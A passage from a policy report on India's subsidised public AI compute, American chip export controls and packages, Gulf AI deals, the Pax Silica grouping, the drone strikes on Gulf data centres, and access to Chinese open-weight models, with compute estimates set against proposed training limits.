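None of these bargains exists yet, and India has built a large pool of public compute without one. Since early 2025 its government, through the IndiaAI Mission, has arranged for Indian companies to rent out AI chips cheaply, and has paid part or all of the bill for startups, universities and public bodies. The programme is a good guide to what a large developing country could get without a bargain. It also helps estimate roughly how soon such a pool would reach an international limit on training.

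### From the tender to the user

The Indian cabinet approved the country's AI mission in March 2024, with a budget of Rs 103.7 billion (a little over $1 billion) over five years. Compute subsidies account for over 40 per cent of the budget, according to an analysis cited in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

Private companies own nearly all the chips. The government invites cloud companies to offer GPUs at an hourly price for each type, and admits those that meet its technical standards. In the first round, 19 companies applied and 10 qualified, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. The lowest bid for each type of chip becomes the reference price. By March 2025 the admitted companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at those prices, according to a later answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025). Companies stay in the scheme for three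 years, and possibly a fourth, according to a press release from NeGD (2025), a government digital agency. During that time they can propose newer chips and revised rates.

The lowest bids averaged about Rs 116 per GPU-hour, which the government said was 42 per cent below the market price. The government then pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill. By July 2025 the average user paid about Rs 65 an hour (roughly 70 US cents), and Rs 92 for an H100, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

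Companies building foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, seem to get better terms. Outlook Business's *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* cites a person familiar with the scheme, who said that the government pays these companies' whole compute bill and that the 40 per cent rate is for other work. But Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support* reports that the subsidy is capped at 40 per cent for these companies too. The amounts committed so far, discussed below, fit the full subsidy better.

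Academics, small firms, startups and public agencies can apply through an online portal. Committees choose the projects and decide how much compute each gets. Model builders applied through a separate call in early 2025 for proposals to build models trained on Indian datasets.

Under the original terms, a company earned nothing from the scheme until it had an approved user, and then earned a very low price. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will instead buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it as applications arrive, officials told Business Standard in *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). This moves the risk of idle chips from the companies to the taxpayer. If the government buys every hour of GPU time at the earlier average of Rs 115, the 10,000 chips would cost about Rs 10 billion a year, as much as the mission's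 entire budget for 2026–27.

### How many chips there are

Ministers usually quote the number of GPUs "onboarded", meaning that a company has committed them to the scheme. These GPUs may not be running, or even installed.

| Date | GPUs committed or approved | GPUs reported as installed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 18,693 | 14,461 |
| June 2025 | 34,333 | Just over 17,300 |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | No figure given |

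The figures for June 2025 come from Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*, and those for March 2026 from a minister's statement reported by IANS (2026). The government announced another 20,000 GPUs in February 2026, which may include the 10,000 now out to tender.

An investor's estimate suggests that few of the chips were in use. Rajan Anandan of Peak XV, a venture capital firm that has invested in Indian AI, said India had fewer than 10,000 active GPUs at the end of 2025 and that the number had since grown tenfold, according to NDTV's *Affordablity Is Key To AI Success In India* (2026). That would put the total near 100,000 today, most of them outside the mission. His figure for 2025 is well below the number the mission had reportedly installed six months earlier. He may have counted only chips in use, or one of the two figures is wrong.

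The 18,693 GPUs in the first round included 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 of the later H200s, together 77 per cent of the total. The rest included chips from AMD, and the scheme also accepts chips from Intel, Amazon and Google. All five companies are American. *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a notice on the government's Digital India site, states that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", presumably Taiwan. The large private projects of Reliance, Yotta and Larsen & Toubro also rely on Nvidia chips, according to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026).

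The government wants to end this dependence. In August 2026 it opened a $13.4 billion fund for the chip industry, according to *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). The article also reports that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hopes for self-sufficiency in about six years. That timeline looks very optimistic for the most advanced AI chips.

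### Who received the compute

By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects, including 78 run by government bodies, 76 by startups and small firms, and 27 by academics and researchers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites a count by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October 2026. Sixteen of these, for builders of foundation models, accounted for Rs 10.58 billion of the Rs 12.75 billion committed, or 83 per cent. Government departments and state companies received another 12.5 per cent. Researchers and students received 0.8 per cent, and some of them were awarded only Rs 18.

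Some concentration is unavoidable, because training a large model takes far more compute than a doctoral project. But the split doesn't match what most startups ask for. An industry source told Business Standard (2026) that more than 60 per cent of those requesting access want GPUs to run finished models (inference). About a quarter of demand is for adapting existing models, and only a small group of companies trains large ones for long periods.

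It is hard to tell how much of the pool subsidised users have taken up. In August 2026 a minister told parliament that the mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool of 38,000 chips could supply that in ten days. But if those hours had used up most of the Rs 12.75 billion, the subsidy would have been over Rs 1,000 an hour, many times the full price of an H100 in the scheme. The minister's figure probably left out the model builders, or one of the figures has a misplaced digit. At the scheme's own prices, the money would pay for about 100 million hours, which the whole pool could supply in less than four months.

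Officials have complained of both shortage and surplus. In 2025, with only half the approved chips installed, they worried about a "supply crunch", according to Outlook Business. In July 2026 Vaishnaw was still promising industry leaders more compute as "the need of the hour", according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). Three months later a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Installation may have caught up with demand, or plenty of people may want the compute but be unable to get committee approval or need a different sort of chip.

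### The models

The mission has selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. The best-known builder is Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup valued at $1.5 billion, which has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Other teams have released a speech-to-speech model, a video generator and a family of multilingual models. The minister's reply to parliament lists these products without test scores, so it shows that the subsidy produced working models but not how good they are.

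Sarvam now plans a trillion-parameter model by early 2027. One of its backers expects it to be globally competitive, but Phoenix notes that it would still be smaller than the best American and Chinese models. Size is a poor measure of quality, though, and a smaller model that handles Tamil or Bhojpuri well may be more useful to an Indian hospital than a larger one that doesn't.

In November 2026 Sarvam began selling access to open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, alongside its own model, through a new service called Token Factory. All the models run on computers in India. This angered many people online who had seen the company as the champion of India's AI independence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that the government replied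 that Sarvam had not misused government support, and that the company said its commercial service ran on GPUs bought with private money.

Sarvam's decision is fairly good evidence that its customers want foreign open models as well as Indian ones. Those models also strengthen India's outside option.

### The government's case and its critics

The government's main argument is price. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that Vaishnaw, announcing the scheme, compared the average Indian bid of Rs 116 an hour with a world price of $2.50 to $3, or up to about Rs 259. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, since the Indian average included cheaper chips than the H100. But even before any subsidy, the higher-end chips averaged Rs 150, well below the world price. The scheme also lets a university pay in rupees for machines in India instead of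 in dollars for a foreign cloud service. Ministers add that it reduces dependence on overseas technology, which is true of models and data centres but hardly of chips.

Sahdev thinks the mission should subsidise data rather than compute. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year regardless of what India does, and a GPU is outdated within a few years. Good data in India's many languages won't be produced without deliberate effort, and a dataset keeps its value for much longer than a GPU. This is a strong argument for spending additional money on data, but a weaker one against subsidising compute at all. Lower prices in 2029 don't help a researcher who needs a cluster this year, and somebody has to train models on the new data.

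Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object more to how the government selects companies. They argue that a few selected companies do not make an industry, and that India has too few firms working in areas such as AI security and testing. They want a system that lets many small teams experiment and fail. The head of Yotta, one of the companies that supply the GPUs, likewise argues in Outlook Business that chips go underused when teams lack the supporting software and data systems. Yotta would presumably benefit from selling those systems too, but the low uptake is consistent with his argument.

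The mission has also spent far less than planned. For 2025–26 the government budgeted Rs 20 billion and then cut the estimate to Rs 8 billion, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). Counting the Rs 10 billion budgeted for 2026–27, the mission's first three financial years account for about 18 per cent of the five-year total. This makes the headline budget a poor guide to the programme's size, but the low spending is partly a result of cheap bids and, since the scheme is short of users, may be better than buying more chips.

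### The pool against a training limit

Suppose that India devoted its whole pool to one model for 90 days, and that each of 38,000 chips sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as an H100 might in a real training run. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

38,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is just inside the range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP where Stauffacher would have binding rules begin. The present pool would pass 10²⁶ FLOP after 76 days, or after 50 days with the 20,000 extra chips. Without those chips, it would take just over two years to reach 10²⁷.

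In practice India could not come close to this. The chips belong to about 15 companies and sit in separate data centres, while a training run needs its chips to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Some are slower than an H100, some may not be installed, and hundreds of projects are entitled to use the rest. A more realistic run might use 4,000 H100s in one place for the same 90 days. It would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is an eighth of the low end of Stauffacher's range but above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

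The models that India has funded are probably smaller still. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters in a model times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training text. Assuming Sarvam trained its 105-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, the run took at most about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A trillion-parameter model trained on the same text would need up to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could need far less, because most models of that size use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

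So India could accept a limit of 10²⁶ today and lose very little. But if the limit stays fixed while the country adds chips and replaces old ones with faster ones, a run above it would become steadily easier, even if the programme aims only to give students and startups enough compute.

How serious this is depends on what the rule limits. A limit on the size of a single training run would not restrict the pool itself, and it would be fairly easy to apply in India because the government approves compute by the hour. On the assumptions above, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours. All sixteen approvals for model builders may come to roughly 75 million hours, so a company would have needed nearly all of them to reach the limit. A cap of, say, 50 million hours per project would not affect current users. But it would not cover private GPUs that a company added to its public allocation, as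 Sarvam could, and other governments would need some way to check India's records.

A limit on the size of data centres is much easier to verify from outside, and it would affect India immediately. The companies in the mission have about 2,500 chips each on average, so many of their sites would probably need a licence under Trager and colleagues' threshold of about 1,000 chips. India might not object to licences issued by its own regulator, but it would surely object to a cap. A cap on data centres would also conflict with any bargain that offered India more compute in return for its signature.

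Stauffacher's version is easier on latecomers because his rules apply only to models that also show capabilities well beyond earlier systems. An Indian model that used 10²⁶ FLOP to catch up with last year's leaders might be exempt. That exemption is debatable, since a model can be dangerous without being new. But few governments outside the frontier states would sign a rule that stopped them from ever catching up.

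### What the users and the state agreed to

In return for compute, Sarvam issued the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are debt that must convert into shares. Free Press Journal reported in June 2026 that these would give the state 1 to 2 per cent of the company, worth $15 million to $30 million at Sarvam's valuation. An official said the government should get some value back for its support. Selected model builders keep the intellectual property in what they make.

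None of these terms limits how capable a model may be. If anything, the shares give the government a slight incentive to favour more capable models, since a shareholder gains when the company builds something better, though a stake this small would hardly influence policy. The government could have asked for more, since it seems to pay most or all of these companies' training bill. It could make tests for dangerous capabilities a condition of the next allocation without needing a treaty. Such tests would give officials a reason to stop a release, though they would not themselves be restraint.

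India paid for the pool with its own money, so it promised other governments nothing in exchange. It is still subject to American rules on chip exports, which Washington can change. Those rules give the United States some influence over India's future compute, but India has made no promise about what it will train.

### Sharing the compute abroad

At the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, an Indian-led working group proposed MAITRI, a platform through which countries could share compute, data and models. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the group with Kenya and Egypt, described it as "non-binding, voluntary, modular", according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Countries would pick the parts they wanted. His outline did not reserve any of India's 38,000 GPUs for foreign users or require members to accept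 safety rules.

Other speakers at the same session were doubtful about sharing chips across borders. Shaun Seow, who runs an alliance of Asian philanthropists, said that a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds made it impractical between countries as far apart as India and Indonesia. Such a delay matters for a live voice service, but much less for training a model or processing a batch of documents overnight. His other objection, that many countries require their data to stay within their borders, is harder to get around. He would rather buyers combined their orders to get better prices from cloud companies. Martin Tisné, the founder of the public-interest AI initiative Current AI, warned against "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because nobody nearby has the data or skills to use them.

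The amounts involved would not be large for India. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology executive, told the session that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5 per cent of that. India's full pool could supply all 2.5 million hours in under three days. Gitau's estimate seems low, since Africa reportedly has 15,000 GPUs, which could supply that many hours in a week. She was probably counting only compute that researchers and startups can get.

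The closest India has come so far to sharing its compute with other countries is a plan to sell it. In October 2026 officials said the government was likely to encourage companies in the mission to sell spare GPU time to customers anywhere in the world. The companies had asked for this because they could not find enough users at home. Foreign customers would have to pay more than the Indian price, which Indian taxpayers subsidise, so a laboratory in Nairobi would buy from Yotta on much the same terms as from any other cloud company.

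## American chips and models offered on conditions

India's public compute runs on chips from American companies, and the US government decides who may buy them. In January 2025 it introduced worldwide quotas on chips. It later turned to promoting sales of complete American AI systems while keeping narrower export controls. It has asked foreign buyers to tighten security and keep their distance from China much more often than it has asked them to limit what they build.

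### The diffusion rule

A week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule. It sorted countries into three tiers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Eighteen allies, including Japan, France and Canada, were exempt from the main restrictions. Adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy advanced chips at all. The other 120 or so countries could buy them only up to a cap. This middle tier included Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates as well as India, Brazil and Kenya.

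Each country in the middle tier could import roughly 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, between 2025 and 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer per year did not count towards the cap, so it would hardly have affected a university in Nairobi. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

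Large buyers could avoid the cap by becoming "validated end users", companies that BIS had approved in advance. They had to protect their buildings and networks, screen staff, vet suppliers and customers, and report to BIS. Some of these security duties would have started only in January 2026, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). In return, a company from a middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. American companies could also get approval to build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

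Even the basic cap was loose by the standards of the proposed treaties. At a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 50,000 H100s would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days and reach 10²⁷ in about 19 months. Stauffacher's range for binding rules starts at 10²⁶. But the cap would have mattered to countries with large plans. India's 38,000 public GPUs would have used about three-quarters of its allowance if they had all been new H100s, and Indian companies were also buying chips for private projects.

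The cap did restrain recipients, since it limited the hardware on which they could train models. But they had not agreed to it, and Washington offered them nothing in return that they could not have bought before. The offer to double the cap also fits the coercion objection that Dennis and colleagues discuss.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but exempted models whose developers had published the weights. It justified the controls as necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. The rule limited where the most capable systems could go, but American developers could still train models of any size at home and make them more capable.

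### From caps to packages

The caps never took effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Chip companies and allied governments had protested against the rule. The administration promised a replacement but took 18 months to formally repeal most of the old rule.

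Meanwhile, the Trump administration began to promote exports. Executive Order 14320 of July 2025 set up a programme to sell "full-stack" packages, which cover everything from chips to finished applications. Its stated goals are to advance American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the Commerce Department selected 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The administration now calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and has renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program.

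The conditions apply mostly to sellers, but they also determine what buyers can get. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each package to include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. A package is presumed to have enough American hardware if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 per cent of any company whose model is in the package. An American company may instead supply and support another developer's open-weight model, unless that developer comes from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

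Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a system for reading X-rays. A consortium could offer it American chips, an American model and a Kenyan company to install them. The consortium could not use DeepSeek's open weights, even on American hardware, or hire a local installer with a Chinese majority owner. In exceptional cases the department may let a foreign "national champion" provide the model, but only in its home country. India's Sarvam could therefore supply the model in a package for India but not for Kenya.

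American officials offer the selected packages to foreign governments and may speed up export-licence reviews and refer buyers to federal lenders, but they do not promise a licence or a loan. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026), written before the selection, argued that the administration had to use the scheme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals industry would pursue anyway. That criticism matters especially for poor countries, because companies already have a commercial reason to sell to Gulf states that can afford data centres, while a clinic in Malawi may need someone else to pay for the service.

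The next phase may suit smaller buyers better. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), companies have been able to apply since 30 November for support for a single deal without offering all five layers. A ministry that only wants a farming application could buy one without a matching data centre. But it would still need the money, and the programme includes no general discount for low-income countries.

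### The rules of November 2026

The replacement controls took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two kinds of restriction, one based on where the chips go and the other on who uses them.

BIS restored earlier licence requirements for countries on several export-control lists, which cover much of the Middle East. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Qualifying American companies do not need these licences for their own data centres in the five countries, although the exporter must report the sale. Microsoft could therefore import chips for a site near Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian cloud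 company. Favouring American owners is a reasonable way to lower the risk of smuggling if they are easier to supervise, but it also makes it harder for Indonesia to own its compute.

Most African and Latin American countries are not on these lists. Buyers in Ghana or Peru face fewer legal obstacles than buyers in Malaysia, but they usually have much less money.

The second restriction covers data centres worldwide that rent large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If two sites share work through a digital link, their capacity may count together.

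The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presented the rule as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies use data centers in third countries to rent American chips they could not legally import. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that controls on remote access should match those on shipments. The concern is plausible, because a Chinese developer does not need to smuggle a GPU out of Malaysia if it can train a model there over the internet.

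The restriction also gives Washington a say in how buyers use chips they already own, because it threatens their future purchases. A data centre that was serving such customers above the threshold before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

### Chips for the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have negotiated some of the largest deals for American AI infrastructure outside the United States. Both are rich, producing roughly $50,000 per person a year in the Emirates and more than $30,000 in Saudi Arabia, compared with about $2,000 in Kenya. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025 generated more than $2 trillion in investment pledges. The plans included Stargate UAE, a campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility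 outside the United States, and Amazon committed $5 billion to an AI hub in Saudi Arabia.

The whole Abu Dhabi site is supposed to reach five gigawatts. G42, an Emirati technology company, agreed to build the first gigawatt as Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip purchases by G42 and Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which were among Nvidia's newest chips at the time.

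A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so each approval was equivalent to about 88,000 H100s. That is nearly six times the number of GPUs reported for all of Africa. If one company's allotment ran as a single cluster at 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. The department required both companies to meet security and reporting standards but announced no limit on the models they could train.

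American companies were to control most of the Emirates' larger chip supply. Under preliminary terms that Reuters reported in May 2025, the country could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. The Emirati company G42 would get a fifth of them, which is still up to 100,000 a year. The rest would go to American companies building there, which would sell cloud services in the region.

Besides paying for American chips, the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home, and to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment and sold stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. These concessions made the chips less likely to reach China and tied the Gulf more closely to American companies,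 but did not make the Gulf's future models less capable.

Poorer states could accept the same security rules, but they could match little else that the Gulf states offered. The chips in one American approval for the Gulf would cost well over $1 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Uganda's government cannot finance data centres in Texas, and if it is already deep in debt, an American loan may not help. It could rent capacity from the Gulf instead, but it would then depend on both the data centre's owner and the American government, which licenses the chips.

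### Pax Silica and its developing members

Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, offers poorer countries another route to American chips and models. Seven governments signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). India and the Philippines joined in 2026, followed by Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* lists no African country among the members.

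Developing members seem to matter mostly for what they can contribute to the supply chain. The Philippines has minerals and agreed to host a 16-square-kilometre economic security zone north of Manila, the grouping's first infrastructure project, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* (2026). Panama has its canal, and The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports a plan called Pax Pass for partners that ship valuable AI supplies through the country. An industrial zone could bring jobs and skills, but it does not give Filipino researchers GPU hours.

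It is unclear how much preferential access members get. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* (2026) reported early in the year that they would have better access to advanced chips and frontier AI, but the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes a non-binding declaration of intent with no new semiconductor policies. Singapore's experience as a founding signatory of Pax Silica supports the second account. Combs' *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in that declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. That week, BIS put Singapore on its list of diversion risks.

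The San Francisco Declaration set up five working groups and imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). India, Qatar and the Emirates were among the signatories. If the groups produce common rules on exports or security, adopting them would count as rule acceptance. A shared commitment to prevent model theft could support any future limit on AI, because limiting developers achieves little if others can steal their models.

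By August, 35 countries had signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, whose text Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. It supports wider access to compute and a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy "secure and trusted" AI. It sets no ceiling on capability and does not require testing for dangerous behaviour. The statement is too vague to stop a signatory from passing a strict safety law, but American diplomats could cite it when objecting to one.

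Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes criticism that the grouping is unfocused, centred on the United States, and missing important countries such as Canada and Mexico, but still considers it useful. The grouping's loose terms let a developing country such as the Philippines seek investment without promising much about its own AI policy, though they also make it harder for the country to complain if the investment fails to arrive.

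### Who may use the models

Most developing countries can buy American models over the internet without any agreement between governments. But leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in some countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its exclusion to companies majority-owned by companies from unsupported countries. A Kenyan business majority-owned by a Chinese company therefore cannot use Anthropic's models, even though Anthropic offers them in Kenya.

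Developers have also restricted access to some models because of what the models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. The company gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers got similar tools.

This limit on deployment by a leading developer was a modest form of leader restraint, but Anthropic chose it alone and gave access first to large, mostly American organisations. People elsewhere benefited when those companies fixed widely used software, but a government in Accra could not use the model to look for flaws in its own tax system. Such restraint reduces access, at least for a time, and the countries with the fewest security staff may struggle most to catch up when attackers get a comparable model.

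### What Washington has asked for

| Condition | Who accepts it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A national cap on chips, dropped before it took effect | Middle-tier countries | Recipient restraint, imposed without their agreement |
| Security, reporting and checks on customers | Chip buyers and data-centre owners | Rule acceptance |
| A licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Data-centre owners and chip sellers | Rule acceptance |
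| No Chinese partners or open models in an export package | Consortia and their local partners | Commercial and diplomatic alignment |
| Investment in American data centres | The United Arab Emirates | Commercial alignment |
| Support for "pro-growth" regulation | Signatories of the AI Opportunity statement | Diplomatic alignment |

Apart from the abandoned diffusion rule, the main American conditions let a recipient build whatever its chips and money allow, as long as it protects the technology and keeps it from China. Even so, a country that has to guard its data centres may build fewer of them, and a small licence quota could work like a cap.

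The United States attached no promise of its own restraint to any of these conditions. It did not offer to cap its own training runs when it capped other countries' chips, nor did it offer this to the Gulf or to Pax Silica's members. Gulf News reports that American policy aims for an "18-month moving gap" over rivals. Whether or not officials use that number, BIS includes continued American technological leadership in its mission. A promise to slow down would conflict with that aim unless China slowed down too.

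American controls may still restrain China, because Chinese developers may take longer to train their next models if they cannot rent enough chips in Malaysia or the Gulf. But that falls well short of a bargain in which the United States and China both accept limits.

### Whether American supply makes a country sovereign

American officials argue that their exports help other countries build sovereign capability. According to Startmag, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, contrasts "innovation sovereignty" with the "digital sovereignty" that some UN forums promote. He thinks digital sovereignty risks "synchronized mediocrity". On this view, a country becomes more capable by building on the best available technology and should not wait until it can make everything itself.

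Good evidence supports part of this. Sarvam trained Indian models on American chips, and Emirati researchers have released their own models, which also relied on American hardware. Neither country would have gained much by waiting for a domestic equivalent of Nvidia. A ministry that owns a data centre can also keep health records in the country and train its own engineers, even if all its GPUs are American.

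But a country is still dependent if another government can revoke its supply. The terms can change quickly. Brazil faced a cap in January 2025, was free of it by May, and needed licences again in November 2026, so an investor planning a data centre in São Paulo could have seen three American policies before the building opened. BIS introduced the latest rule without prior notice or public comment, although it is accepting comments until January 2027.

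Helberg told Congress that "dependency is vulnerability", according to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. He was arguing for secure supply chains, but a Brazilian official could make the same argument about depending on Nvidia. A Commerce Department official quoted by the International Trade Administration said the department wants the next generation of AI infrastructure abroad to use American "technology, standards, and values". That is a fair aim for an exporter, but it also gives buyers a reason to keep a second supplier. Many countries can use China's open models as an alternative for software, but they have much less of an alternative for chips.

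Recipients can reduce this dependence by owning some hardware and keeping usable open weights. Neither step would protect them from a physical attack.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three groups of data centres serving Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Cloud companies separate these groups so that one can take over if another fails, but that protection failed for many customers because two went down at once.

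The strikes disrupted civilian services. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* reports outages at Careem, a ride-hailing service, and at the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, as well as trouble for customers of large banks such as Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. Kahn similarly reports failures in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. These accounts support Stauffacher's description of the disruption, although they date the strikes to March and he puts them in June. The detailed reports mostly concern people in the Emirates, where the data centres stood, so they are weaker evidence about the effects on other countries that relied on those sites.

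Foreign ownership probably made the sites more attractive targets. Iranian media said the attacks were meant to reveal how data centres supported enemy militaries, and an Iranian news agency listed the offices and infrastructure of American technology companies as legitimate targets. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military was using the buildings it hit. A bank's customers could not have known either, but the bank had exposed them to a conflict with the United States by choosing an American cloud company for its price and reliability.

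Local ownership would have solved only part of the problem, because a national data centre in Abu Dhabi would also have been within range of Iranian drones, and a smaller operator might have had no spare site. Amazon advised its customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict. RUSI points out that being able to relocate is an argument against keeping everything within one country, but that this depends on whether national law lets essential services run abroad. A government planning shared compute would have to settle that legal question and pay for spare capacity before an emergency.

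## China's open models and the World AI Cooperation Organization

A bank that had stored a copy of an open-weight model could have restarted it after the strikes on any suitable machines it could find. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. These are the easiest alternative to American supply for developing countries, and governments and companies already use them. The Chinese government has also created a diplomatic channel for access, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026 and which is still being set up.

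### What a download provides

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. A month later it was the highest-ranked open-weight model on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, the flagship model it launched in mid-November and described as a rival to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Singapore, which chose Alibaba's Qwen for its national programme, can keep using the versions it has downloaded, but if it wants Qwen4-Max, it will have to depend on Alibaba much as it would on an American company.

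A health ministry that downloads a model can run it on its own servers, so patient records never leave the building. It can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples such as notes from local clinics. Nobody can raise the price or switch the model off. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, stresses that somebody else has already paid for the training. Countries without GPUs can download smaller versions that run on conventional servers. The Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 came with official instructions and compressed versions for local machines. Compressed versions store each parameter with fewer bits. At four bits each, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

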